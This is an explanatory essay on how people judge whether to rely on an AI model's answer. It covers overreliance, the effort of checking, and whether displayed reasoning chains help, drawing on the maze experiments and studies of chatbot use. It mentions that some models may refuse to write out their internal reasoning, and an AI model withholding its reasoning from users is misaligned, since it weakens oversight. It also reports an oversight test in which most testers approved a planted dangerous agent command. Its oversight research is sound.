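# Judging whether to trust an AI model's answer: the effort it takes, and whether human-like reasoning chains reduce it

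## Relying on a model's answer, and the case for showing its reasoning

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. People who take advice from a model therefore have to decide whether to act on each answer, which takes effort. Many systems can now display a reasoning chain beside the answer. This is step-by-step text in ordinary language, which users read as an account of how the model reached the answer. The chain is meant to help them judge the answer with less effort and make better decisions.

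Suppose a hospital pharmacist has to approve a dose of levofloxacin, an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the body. The patient is an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg. His blood contains 1.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. An AI model recommends 750 mg every 24 hours. The pharmacist can accept the recommendation, change it, or reject it and work out a dose alone.

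The recommendation is wrong. Pharmacists estimate kidney function with a standard formula, (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), which for this patient gives 60 × 60 ÷ 108, or about 33 mL a minute. At that level the usual schedule is 750 mg every 48 hours, half as often. The patient's record listed his weight as 132 pounds, but the model used the number as kilograms and got an estimate of 73, which requires no dose adjustment.

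The model's recommendation is advice, meaning an answer given to someone who still has to make the decision. Reliance is what that person does with the advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, as when the pharmacist approves the 24-hour schedule. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, as when the model reads the weight correctly but the pharmacist rejects its answer anyway. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

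A count of overreliance errors means little without a count of underreliance errors, and vice versa. Suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 doses right. A pharmacist who approves all of them commits ten errors of overreliance and none of underreliance, and so relies appropriately 90 times without having judged anything. A more suspicious colleague who rejects ten at random can expect to stop one bad dose and reject nine good ones, which raises the total number of errors from ten to eighteen. The colleague needs discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reasoning chain is worth showing if it improves the pharmacist's discrimination or maintains it with less effort.

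### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A pharmacist who approves the dose may or may not trust the model. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, Lee and See distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They defined trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They linked trust to reliance using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow.

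Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust or distrust of a machine. Lee and See point to lack of time, workload, the operator's confidence in doing the job unaided, and cases where using the machine takes more effort than it saves. A pharmacist who doubts the model may still approve its dose at the end of a shift with forty orders waiting, and another who trusts it may recalculate every dose because the hospital requires it. A questionnaire about trust would give the wrong idea of how either of them behaves.

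People trusted machines too much or too little long before chatbots. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. One remedy is calibration, a match between how much a person trusts a machine and how capable it is. Lee and See add a more demanding property, resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. The difference matters for single answers, because a pharmacist could trust a model exactly as much as its 90 per cent record justifies and still not know which ten doses in a hundred are wrong.

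Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it relative to a contract, an explicit statement of what the user expects from the model, such as a correct dose. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. People can trust a model that lacks this capability, or fail to trust one that has it. The paper calls trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by measuring a person's trust, making the model worse or replacing it with a perfect one, and measuring again. The more the person's trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

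They illustrate this with a system whose large budget paid for both an accurate model and a polished interface. A user who trusts the system because of its interface will go on trusting it if the model gets worse, so that trust was never warranted, although it did no harm while the model was good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also holds that appropriate trust need not be warranted. A pharmacist who approves a correct dose because the accompanying text reads well is right by luck. A fluent reasoning chain could produce unwarranted trust in the same way as the polished interface, and a single correct decision would not reveal that the trust was unwarranted.

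Showing a model's reasoning could help users decide when to trust its answers, even though the answers stay the same. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing. Users then learn from an explanation that the model's errors follow a pattern. A credit-scoring model, for instance, might do well on some groups of applicants and badly on others. The model's accuracy is still 50 per cent, but users now know when to believe it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A pharmacist facing a single order needs this kind of help.

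They also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust rests on the model's record or on tests, much as a patient might trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust rests on reasoning that the user can observe. The user has to understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process has to match the user's prior idea of how to reason about the task. Someone with no such idea gains nothing from seeing the reasoning, however simple it is. The pharmacist knows how a dose calculation for weak kidneys should go, but the patient's family, reading the same text, probably does not.

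### What users actually see

Three different kinds of text can serve as a reasoning chain. A raw trace is the unedited intermediate text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace's practical purpose as extra room for computation. That purpose does not make it pleasant to read. A reasoning summary is a shorter version of the raw trace, usually also written by a model, which the user sees instead of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model generates after the answer, and it is not presented as a record of how the model reached that answer.

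The pharmacist's chance of catching the slip depends on which of these is on the screen. The raw trace might give the patient's weight as 132 kg somewhere in pages of other working. A summary might include that weight, or might say only that kidney function is adequate. A post-hoc explanation might contain a strong argument for the standard schedule, since that schedule is correct for a patient with a clearance of 73.

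OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw trace from customers who build products on their main models. OpenAI states in its current developer guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, that it does not expose raw reasoning and that it returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. The hidden text can run from a few hundred tokens (short pieces of words) to tens of thousands. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, its guide for models up to Claude Fable 5.2, that no display setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and Anthropic's recent models return no reasoning text by default, so that the answer starts to appear sooner. Anthropic also warns that several of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

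Google describes the same practice in a guide that covers models up to Gemini 3.8. The customer pays for the model's full "thoughts" but receives only a summary of them. In a second guide, *Gemini thinking*, Google tells developers that they must switch summaries on, because the default output is only the answer. So if a firm builds a pharmacy tool on any of these models and keeps the default settings, its users will see no reasoning chain unless the answer happens to include an explanation.

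Those guides apply to products that other firms build. The companies decide separately what their own chat apps display, and the best descriptions of that come from researchers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summarised version of the trace. Lack and colleagues add that users sometimes see only a brief status label, such as "planning" or "evaluating".

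Some other models still expose their raw traces. Palod and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in their research for this reason. OpenAI also exposes the raw traces of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks firms that host these models to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it, and says that its own hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

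Users don't need to turn on a setting to get a post-hoc explanation. They can ask for one, and models often give one unprompted. Anthropic published an example in which a Claude model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning summary works through Euclid's algorithm in a few lines and gets 21. The answer then starts explaining the algorithm again. However faithful this second explanation may look, it comes after the result, and it is the only working many users will see.

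### The argument in five premises

When a model gives an unexpected response, Google advises developers to study the thought summary, see how the model broke down the task, and steer it towards a better result. This is one argument for showing reasoning, but those developers already suspect that something is wrong. The pharmacist has no such warning, and the case for showing reasoning to ordinary users has to cover people who do not know which answers to doubt.

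Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, expect people to check an answer only when the effort is low enough. A reasoning chain can reduce the effort to that level if its presentation lets people find the steps on which the answer depends. The full argument that this leads to better decisions needs five premises.

1. **Judging an answer costs effort, and people economise on it.** The premise fails if people already check every answer that deserves it, whatever the checking cost (the time and effort needed to find out whether an answer is right).
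2. **A human-like chain lowers that cost.** It does not if reading and testing the chain takes as much time, or puts as much cognitive load on attention and working memory, as checking the answer directly.
3. **The content of the chain bears on whether the answer is right.** This is false if wrong answers come with chains that look as sound, even to a careful and competent reader, as the chains that come with right answers.
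4. **Readers use the chain to check, and not as a reason to stop checking.** The premise breaks down if the chain makes readers accept more answers without making them any better at telling which ones are wrong.
5. **Better judgments of single answers produce better joint decisions.** This fails if people who have become better at spotting wrong answers still end up, together with the model, making final decisions that are no better than before.

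In the good version of the pharmacist's case, all five hold. The summary lists the weight as 132 kg, and the pharmacist, who has the record open, sees that the number is in pounds there. This check takes a few seconds, whereas recalculating the dose would take a few minutes. The pharmacist then redoes the last step and orders the dose every 48 hours.

The argument needs all of its premises. Premise 2 has little value without premise 3, because text that is easy to read but tells the reader nothing makes a judgment quicker but no better. In a sample from OpenAI's guide, the question is the capital of France and the answer is a single sentence naming Paris. The summary describes the answer as a well-known fact and mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm. A reader who doubted the answer would find nothing in the summary to test. Premise 3 does not strictly require faithfulness, the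 degree to which a chain reports what actually produced the answer, since a reader can test a written proof regardless of what produced it. But if a recommendation depends on a misread record, a chain that leaves out the misreading is not much use.

The argument also applies to some readers more than others. Palod and colleagues point out that a user who can verify an answer independently does not depend on the explanation, while a user with too little background cannot engage with it. They therefore study people who know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to confirm the answer. The pharmacist can confirm the dose, but doing so takes minutes, so the chain has to save time. For the people Palod and colleagues have in mind, it has to replace a check they could not make at all, which requires a much stronger version of premise 3.

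Premises 1 and 4 are in tension. If people try to save effort, the easiest thing to do with a chain is to glance at it, notice that it looks like careful work, and approve the answer. Lack and colleagues think this danger is serious enough that they would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. On their account, step-by-step prose encourages readers to see the model as something that reasons. Once readers also credit it with superior knowledge, they may let its conclusion replace their own weighing of the evidence. This is an argument about how deference could arise, and Lack and colleagues concede that a chain does not necessarily increase it. But evidence for premise 1 cannot count simply as support for showing reasoning, because the desire to save effort that makes an easier check attractive also makes it attractive to skip the check.

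Premise 5 can fail even when the reader correctly rejects the model's answer. A pharmacist who rejects the 24-hour schedule still has to choose another, and may choose badly. Spending time on that order also leaves less for the next one, where the model's error may be harder to see.

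## What it costs to check an answer, and when people bother

Recalculating the levofloxacin dose takes the pharmacist a few minutes, and forty orders may be waiting. If premise 1 is right, the time needed to check an answer influences whether people check it.

### Where the effort comes from

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why students learn little from some ways of teaching. The theory starts from the fact that people can hold only a few items in working memory at once. The material itself creates intrinsic load, which grows with the number of elements a person has to consider together. Intrinsic load falls with expertise, because an expert can treat several facts as one familiar pattern. The way the material is presented adds extraneous load.

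The pharmacist faces both kinds of load. Age, weight, creatinine and the formula have to be considered together in any layout. But if the weight is on one screen and the calculator on another, the pharmacist also has to carry a number between them, which is purely a layout problem. A reasoning chain that puts the inputs beside the result removes that problem and divides the calculation into steps that a reader can test one at a time. But the chain is also more text to read, and a long or disorderly one adds extraneous load of its own, so the theory doesn't establish whether chains make checking easier.

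Checking an answer also requires people to assess their own judgment. A pharmacist who reads a reasoning chain and finds nothing wrong still has to decide whether they would have noticed a flaw. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, classify this work as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. They argue that using generative AI requires a lot of it, because people who used to produce text, code or designs now spend their time evaluating them. Metacognitive demand adds to cognitive load but is distinct from it. For example, typing a prompt instead of speaking it takes more effort but hardly any more self-monitoring.

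People who evaluate a model's output need confidence in their own judgment that matches their overall ability and is higher when they are right than when they are wrong. Lee and See use the terms calibration and resolution for the same two properties of trust. In a chess experiment that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, players' confidence in their own ability predicted how much they relied on an AI's advice, but their confidence in the AI did not.

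Effort can also lower people's standards. The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman found that when reasoning problems took longer to solve, participants settled for answers they were less confident in, even when they could reply "I don't know". Ease can also mislead people, who judge an answer more likely to be correct if it appears sooner after the question. Tankelevitch and colleagues infer that a model's speed and fluency may inflate users' confidence in the output and in their own ability to evaluate it, and so reduce the effort they put into evaluation. Much of their evidence comes from puzzles, memory tests and older decision aids, and they call for direct tests with generative AI.

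### Measuring the effort

Researchers measure cognitive load mainly with questionnaires, timing, a second task or physiological signals. On any of these measures, someone who skipped the check can look like someone who found it easy.

The standard questionnaire is NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, frustration and success. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those that mattered most to the person. The score depends on memory and on each person's idea of what counts as hard. It also covers the whole task, so it does not separate the effort of reading a reasoning chain from the effort of checking it, or intrinsic load from extraneous load.

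Time is easy to record and does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is ambiguous. A pharmacist who approves an order in ten seconds may have seen that every input matches the record, or may not have looked. One who takes three minutes may be checking carefully, struggling with confusing text or answering the phone.

Giving participants a second task measures their spare mental capacity more directly. They might press a key whenever they hear a tone while they evaluate answers. Slow or missed presses suggest that the evaluation is taking up more of their attention. But the tones take up attention too, so they may change the checking that researchers want to observe, and participants can keep up with the tones by neglecting the answers.

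Physiological signals avoid this interruption. Mental effort widens the pupils and changes heart rhythm and the brain's electrical activity, so sensors can track it from second to second. But pupils also respond to light, and the heart responds to stress and movement. Even a clean signal shows only how hard people are working, not whether a pharmacist is testing a dose or trying to make sense of a badly written reasoning chain.

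### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule connects effort to behaviour. A person checks an answer when

believed chance of error × loss from an error × chance that checking finds it > checking cost.

The loss from an error and the effort of checking have to be measured in the same units, such as money or minutes. Suppose a person believes that 20 per cent of answers like this one are wrong, an undetected error loses them 100 minutes, and a check finds 90 per cent of errors. The check then saves 0.2 × 100 × 0.9 = 18 minutes on average, before counting the time it takes. If it takes 25 minutes, the person skips it. If a reasoning chain reduces that to 10, the person checks and saves 8 minutes on average.

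The same chain may also reassure the reader by looking like careful work. If it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of error to 8 per cent, the check is worth only 0.08 × 100 × 0.9 = 7.2, so the reader skips it even though the chain has cut the effort of checking by 60 per cent, to 10. With that much reassurance, the chain would have to cut the effort below 7.2 to prompt a check.

Reading only the chain can also lower the chance of finding an error. A pharmacist who doesn't open the record will miss a misread weight that the chain leaves out. If this shortcut finds 40 per cent of errors instead of 90, it is worth 0.2 × 100 × 0.4 = 8 to someone who still believes that one answer in five is wrong, which is also less than a cost of 10.

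The rule is a simplification. Finding an error doesn't always avoid the whole loss, because the replacement answer may be wrong too, and the rule leaves out the harm from rejecting right answers by mistake. It also doesn't specify whose loss counts. A wrong dose harms the patient, while the pharmacist may face a complaint or an incident report. People who bear only part of the loss will check less often than the full loss would justify.

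### The maze experiments

In most earlier experiments, explanations had left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that those explanations had saved people hardly any work. For example, reading a written explanation of the answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as reading the passage itself. The researchers therefore ran five experiments, with 731 people in total, varying the effort and benefits of checking.

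Participants recruited online had to decide which of four exits was the true way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved in pilot tests. Easy mazes measured 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, either a highlighted line along the AI's path or the same path written out in words ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

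People practised alone and then with the AI. They learned after each practice maze whether they had been right, but got no such feedback during the test. Those with easy and medium mazes did thirty, six of which came with wrong suggestions, and those with hard mazes did fifteen. Overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepted.

The table gives the results of the first four experiments. A positive number means more overreliance under the condition named first. The numbers are in the units of the statistical model, not percentage points. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a difference.

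| Experiment | People | Comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task difficulty | 340 | Exit only v. highlighted path, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | | Same, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | | Same, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2. Harder explanation | 340, of whom 170 new | Written v. highlighted path, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | | Same, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
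| 3. Easier explanation | 286, of whom 31 new | Exit only v. path that stops at the wall, hard mazes | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| | | Exit only v. path that turns blue at the wall, hard mazes | 41.70 (5.06 to 153.76) |
| 4. Payment | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent v. 50 cents per correct maze, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

Without an explanation, people overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where it saved the most work. The result held in the fourth experiment, where people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more. These findings support the rule's cost and loss terms.

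In the hard mazes, people with the highlighted path also got more answers right overall, so overreliance probably didn't fall just because they had become more suspicious of every suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

The fifth experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggested exit and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation. The offer for the explained maze started at 50 credits, then fell when they accepted it and rose when they refused, moving towards the amount at which they liked both options equally. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, a difference worth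 roughly two cents.

The written directions are the closest thing in these experiments to a reasoning chain. They were complete and step by step, and they always contained the error when there was one. Yet at every level of difficulty, people who read them overrelied about as much as people who had no explanation. To use the directions, a person had to match each word to a square of the maze, and that apparently took too much effort. So readers may not use a chain that contains everything they need if connecting it to the problem takes a lot of work.

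Overreliance fell to zero when the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall. However, only 15 people saw this version, and each saw very few wrong suggestions. It also required a program that could already identify where the AI had broken the rules, and a real system that could detect its own illegal step could usually avoid taking it. The result is evidence that people reject advice once they can see that it is wrong, but it does not show that a model can make errors it hasn't detected this visible.

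Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust out of the experiments. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, called its answers "suggestions" and avoided describing it in human terms. This helped isolate the effect of effort, but it also means the maze experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a reasoning chain makes people think an error is less likely. The researchers had earlier started two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages. The easy condition used one paragraph and the hard condition used five, with the answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both experiments early when no large effect appeared. Many participants reported skimming for keywords, so five paragraphs may not have been much harder than one. Even so, the clearest support for the rule comes from mazes, and the attempt to show it with ordinary text did not succeed.

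### How often people check in practice

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of checking in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify the message each user sent after an answer. A message counted as checking if it asked for evidence, grounds or confirmation, and as challenging if it disputed the answer or offered a correction. Of 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations, 28.7 per cent checked or challenged the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible objection.

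This does not mean that people check 29 per cent of answers. Someone who looks up a fact in another window and then continues the conversation counts as accepting the answer, and someone who reads the answer and leaves is not counted. A person who challenges an answer may have already known it was wrong without checking. One of the collections consists of conversations that users chose to share publicly, which may not be typical.

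The figure also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70 per cent of the answers that qualified. Such conversations made up 14.0 per cent of those about technical help and 5.2 per cent of those about writing. The checking rule would predict this gap, since faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, while the faults in a paragraph are rarely obvious. Biswas and Lin did not test that explanation.

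Most answers also gave users little to inspect. About 32 per cent invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, or perhaps 21 per cent after allowing for false matches. Only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. Some records also included the model's reasoning text. In one collection, users were more likely to check or challenge an answer that came with this text, although they still accepted most answers. In the other, they were somewhat less likely to challenge such answers and about equally likely to check them. The collections differed in their models, users and tasks, so these opposite patterns cannot show how displaying reasoning affects checking.

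Questioning the model may not achieve much anyway. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people. The participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip under a time limit that made the chatbot's help necessary. Participants with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those with high overreliance often skipped that first reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the statement. Biswas and Lin's method could count such a question as a check.

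Better figures are scarce for the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer as their own. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to these services and found that direct studies in real settings remain rare. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. Most of this research can therefore show that people accepted a wrong answer, but not whether they never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error.

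Their review does offer some support for the idea that the effort of checking matters. Sources and visible inconsistencies, which make an answer easier to check, reduced reliance on wrong answers more consistently than general warnings did. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Such a warning might make people think every answer is slightly more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't make any answer easier to check.

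The problem is clearest with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because a developer who reads every command will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are safe.

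A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline fits the rule, because a long run of harmless requests would lower testers' estimate of the chance that the next one is harmful, but fatigue could also explain it.

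The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have cared less about mistakes than developers at work would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, the failure rate is so high that even a much more careful group would probably miss many dangerous commands. Claude Code users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39 per cent of those the agent proposes before starting work. A plan affects much more of the work than a single command does, so it is more worth reading, but users may also reject plans without errors because they want something different.

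Work that looks finished may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares ordinary conversations with those in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool. When there was an artifact, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026. This is only a correlation, and people who ask for a document may differ in other ways from people who ask a question. They may also test a document or program outside the chat, where Anthropic would not see it.

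### When less effort is a gain

If people save effort partly by not checking, a lower workload is not in itself a point in favour of reasoning chains. In the worked example, a reassured reader skips a check that would have taken effort worth 10. If answers with chains like this one are wrong only 8 per cent of the time, the check was worth 7.2, and the reader is better off by 2.8 for skipping it. If 20 per cent of them are still wrong, the check was worth 18, and the reader is worse off by 8. A workload questionnaire would record the same relief in both cases.

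Cau and Spano (2025) encountered this ambiguity in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, a study of loan decisions. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. One kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes how an application would have to differ for the AI to decide the other way, for example by listing a higher income. When the AI was right, people with counterfactual explanations relied on it more and had a lower cognitive load, even though they found these explanations harder to understand than others.

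This is a benefit, since people accepted good advice with less work. But users do not know in advance which predictions are right, so the value of the explanations also depends on what happens when the AI is wrong. Cau and Spano report that counterfactual explanations improved accuracy overall, although elsewhere in the paper they call this only a potential improvement. They also found that people relied more on the AI and had a lower load when it expressed high confidence. A confidence score gives users nothing in the application to check, so the lower load here may well mean that they thought less about the decision.

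Checking less at each step can also free people to check where it matters more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. The Decoder describes the increase in interventions as small. These users may have learned to save their attention for when something looks wrong, which could be better supervision than approving fifty commands in a row. They may also have come to trust the agent too much. We can't tell from the number of interruptions alone, without knowing how many mistakes users caught and how many they missed.

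## What makes reasoning human-like, and whether it is easier to follow

According to premise 2, a human-like reasoning chain makes an answer easier to check. "Human-like" can refer to the chain's wording, its organisation or the process that produced it. A chain can be human-like in one of these ways without the others, and not all of them save the reader work.

### Wording, organisation and process

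A chain has human-like wording if it sounds like a person thinking aloud, with "I", "wait" and hedges such as "probably". A model that recommends the levofloxacin dose might produce this:

> Hmm, he's 80, so I should be careful about his kidneys. Wait, let me look at the creatinine. It's a bit high, but probably not high enough to matter. Okay, 750 mg every 24 hours feels right.

The pharmacist can read this in seconds but can check almost none of it, because it contains no weight, formula or estimate of kidney function.

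A chain has human-like organisation if it splits the work into steps that a person can follow one at a time. This one does, although it sounds nothing like a person thinking aloud:

> 1. Age 80, weight 132 kg, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL.
> 2. Clearance = (140 − 80) × 132 ÷ (72 × 1.5) = 73 mL a minute.
> 3. Clearance of 50 or more: 750 mg every 24 hours.

With the record open, the pharmacist can find the mistake in the first line, because 132 is the weight in pounds.

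A human-like process means that the model gets to its answer as a person would. Readable text doesn't prove this, since a model could settle on the most common dose and then write the three steps to fit. The reverse is also possible. A model could estimate kidney function and apply the right rule, as a pharmacist does, and leave only this behind:

> 132 肾 73 过 q24h

The characters mean "kidney" and "pass", and "q24h" is a prescriber's abbreviation for "every 24 hours". Real traces sometimes mix languages too. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) points out that traces from R1-Zero, a model trained by the Chinese company DeepSeek, switched between English and Chinese, and that DeepSeek gave the released version, R1, extra training to reduce this.

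Organisation is the most promising way to reduce the effort of checking, because it turns one large check into several small ones. Wording could help in a narrower way. If the chain included "the record gives 132, presumably in kilograms", the word "presumably" would show the pharmacist which step to check. But hedges are useful only if they appear more often beside mistakes than elsewhere, so a model that writes "wait" throughout its reasoning only makes the chain longer.

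A human-like process can't by itself make an answer easier to check, because the reader sees only the text. But it could reduce the need for checking. What Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust requires the model's true process to match the user's idea of how to do the task. A pharmacist who knew that a model calculated doses properly would have less need to check each one.

### Do models reason as people do?

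Some researchers test whether a model's process is human-like by comparing the length of its trace with the time people take on the same problem. De Varda and colleagues did this in 2025 with DeepSeek R1 and seven kinds of reasoning task. According to Hu and Wang's summary in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. The correlation averaged 0.57 within each kind of task and was 0.97 across the seven kinds, where 1 would be a perfect match.

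Critics doubted that this showed much about how the model works. Vankov and colleagues found long traces even for "2 + 2 = ?" and suggested that models have simply learned to write at length. Dujmović argued that birds and cars can also behave alike in some respects while working differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had found a match in how much effort problems take, and were not claiming that people and models follow the same steps.

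Hu and Wang varied the reasoning-effort setting on two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The match with human response times barely changed, but this was a weak test because the setting hardly affected the length of many traces. Their arithmetic comparisons are more informative. In 47 of 48, the models wrote more for the version that should be harder, such as adding three numbers instead of two. The larger model also wrote noticeably more when a sum in digits required carrying, which slows people down too. A general tendency to write at length wouldn't easily produce such a specific pattern.

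The match also extends to abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of facts. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that the effort of models and people is related on these problems, and that they tend to make similar errors. Similar errors are a problem for someone checking an answer, because people are probably least likely to notice mistakes they would have made themselves.

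A match in effort could still help readers if a long trace reliably indicated a hard problem, because they could then check only those answers. But trace length can stop matching difficulty when a problem is unfamiliar. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a small model trained on complicated mazes. When they gave it a trivial problem with no walls between start and goal, it often produced an extremely long trace and still failed.

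A model's reasoning can also keep looking human when its effort no longer matches people's. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger model's traces, a method called distillation. In an experiment that Hu and Wang cite, the imitating models still produced extended reasoning, but the correlation between its length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Someone reading only the text would have had no obvious way to detect the change.

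### How hard different chains are to read

For readers, the text of a chain therefore matters more than the process that produced it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people in the United States to rate four kinds of chain, with 25 people rating each kind. Each participant saw five examples, each containing a list of dated facts about a person, a question about which job or position overlapped with another, a model's answer and a chain.

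One group read raw traces in the style of DeepSeek R1. A second read summaries of R1's traces, and a third read post-hoc explanations of its answers, both based on text by GPT-4o-mini. The last group read short "correct traces", which a program made by filling a fixed template with the relevant facts. People rated each chain from 1 to 5 and, at the end, answered three NASA-TLX questions about their workload.

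| Type of chain | "I could follow each step" (higher is better) | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| Correct trace from a template | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.86 | 2.42 |

Raw traces did worst on every question. Templates had the lowest score for mental demand, but post-hoc explanations had the lowest score for effort. Templates may have taken more effort because they gave the fact that answered the question but didn't explain why the other facts were irrelevant, so a careful reader still had to go through the list.

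The exact figures need some caution. Bhambri and colleagues call them medians, but 25 whole-number ratings can't have a median of 4.65, so they are presumably averages of some kind. The figures for mental demand also don't fit well with the significance tests, which found a statistically significant difference only between raw traces and templates. The gaps between raw traces and the summaries (p = 0.055) or explanations (p = 0.21) were not significant, although gaps of almost two points on a five-point scale should be easy to detect with groups of this size. For effort and frustration, all the differences from raw traces were significant.

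A longer paper by the same researchers, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), includes the chains themselves. One question is which position the French politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. The raw trace opens with "Hmm" and runs to about 320 words, many of them about whether the singular "position" allows two answers. The explanation is about 200 words long, the summary 80 and the template 40.

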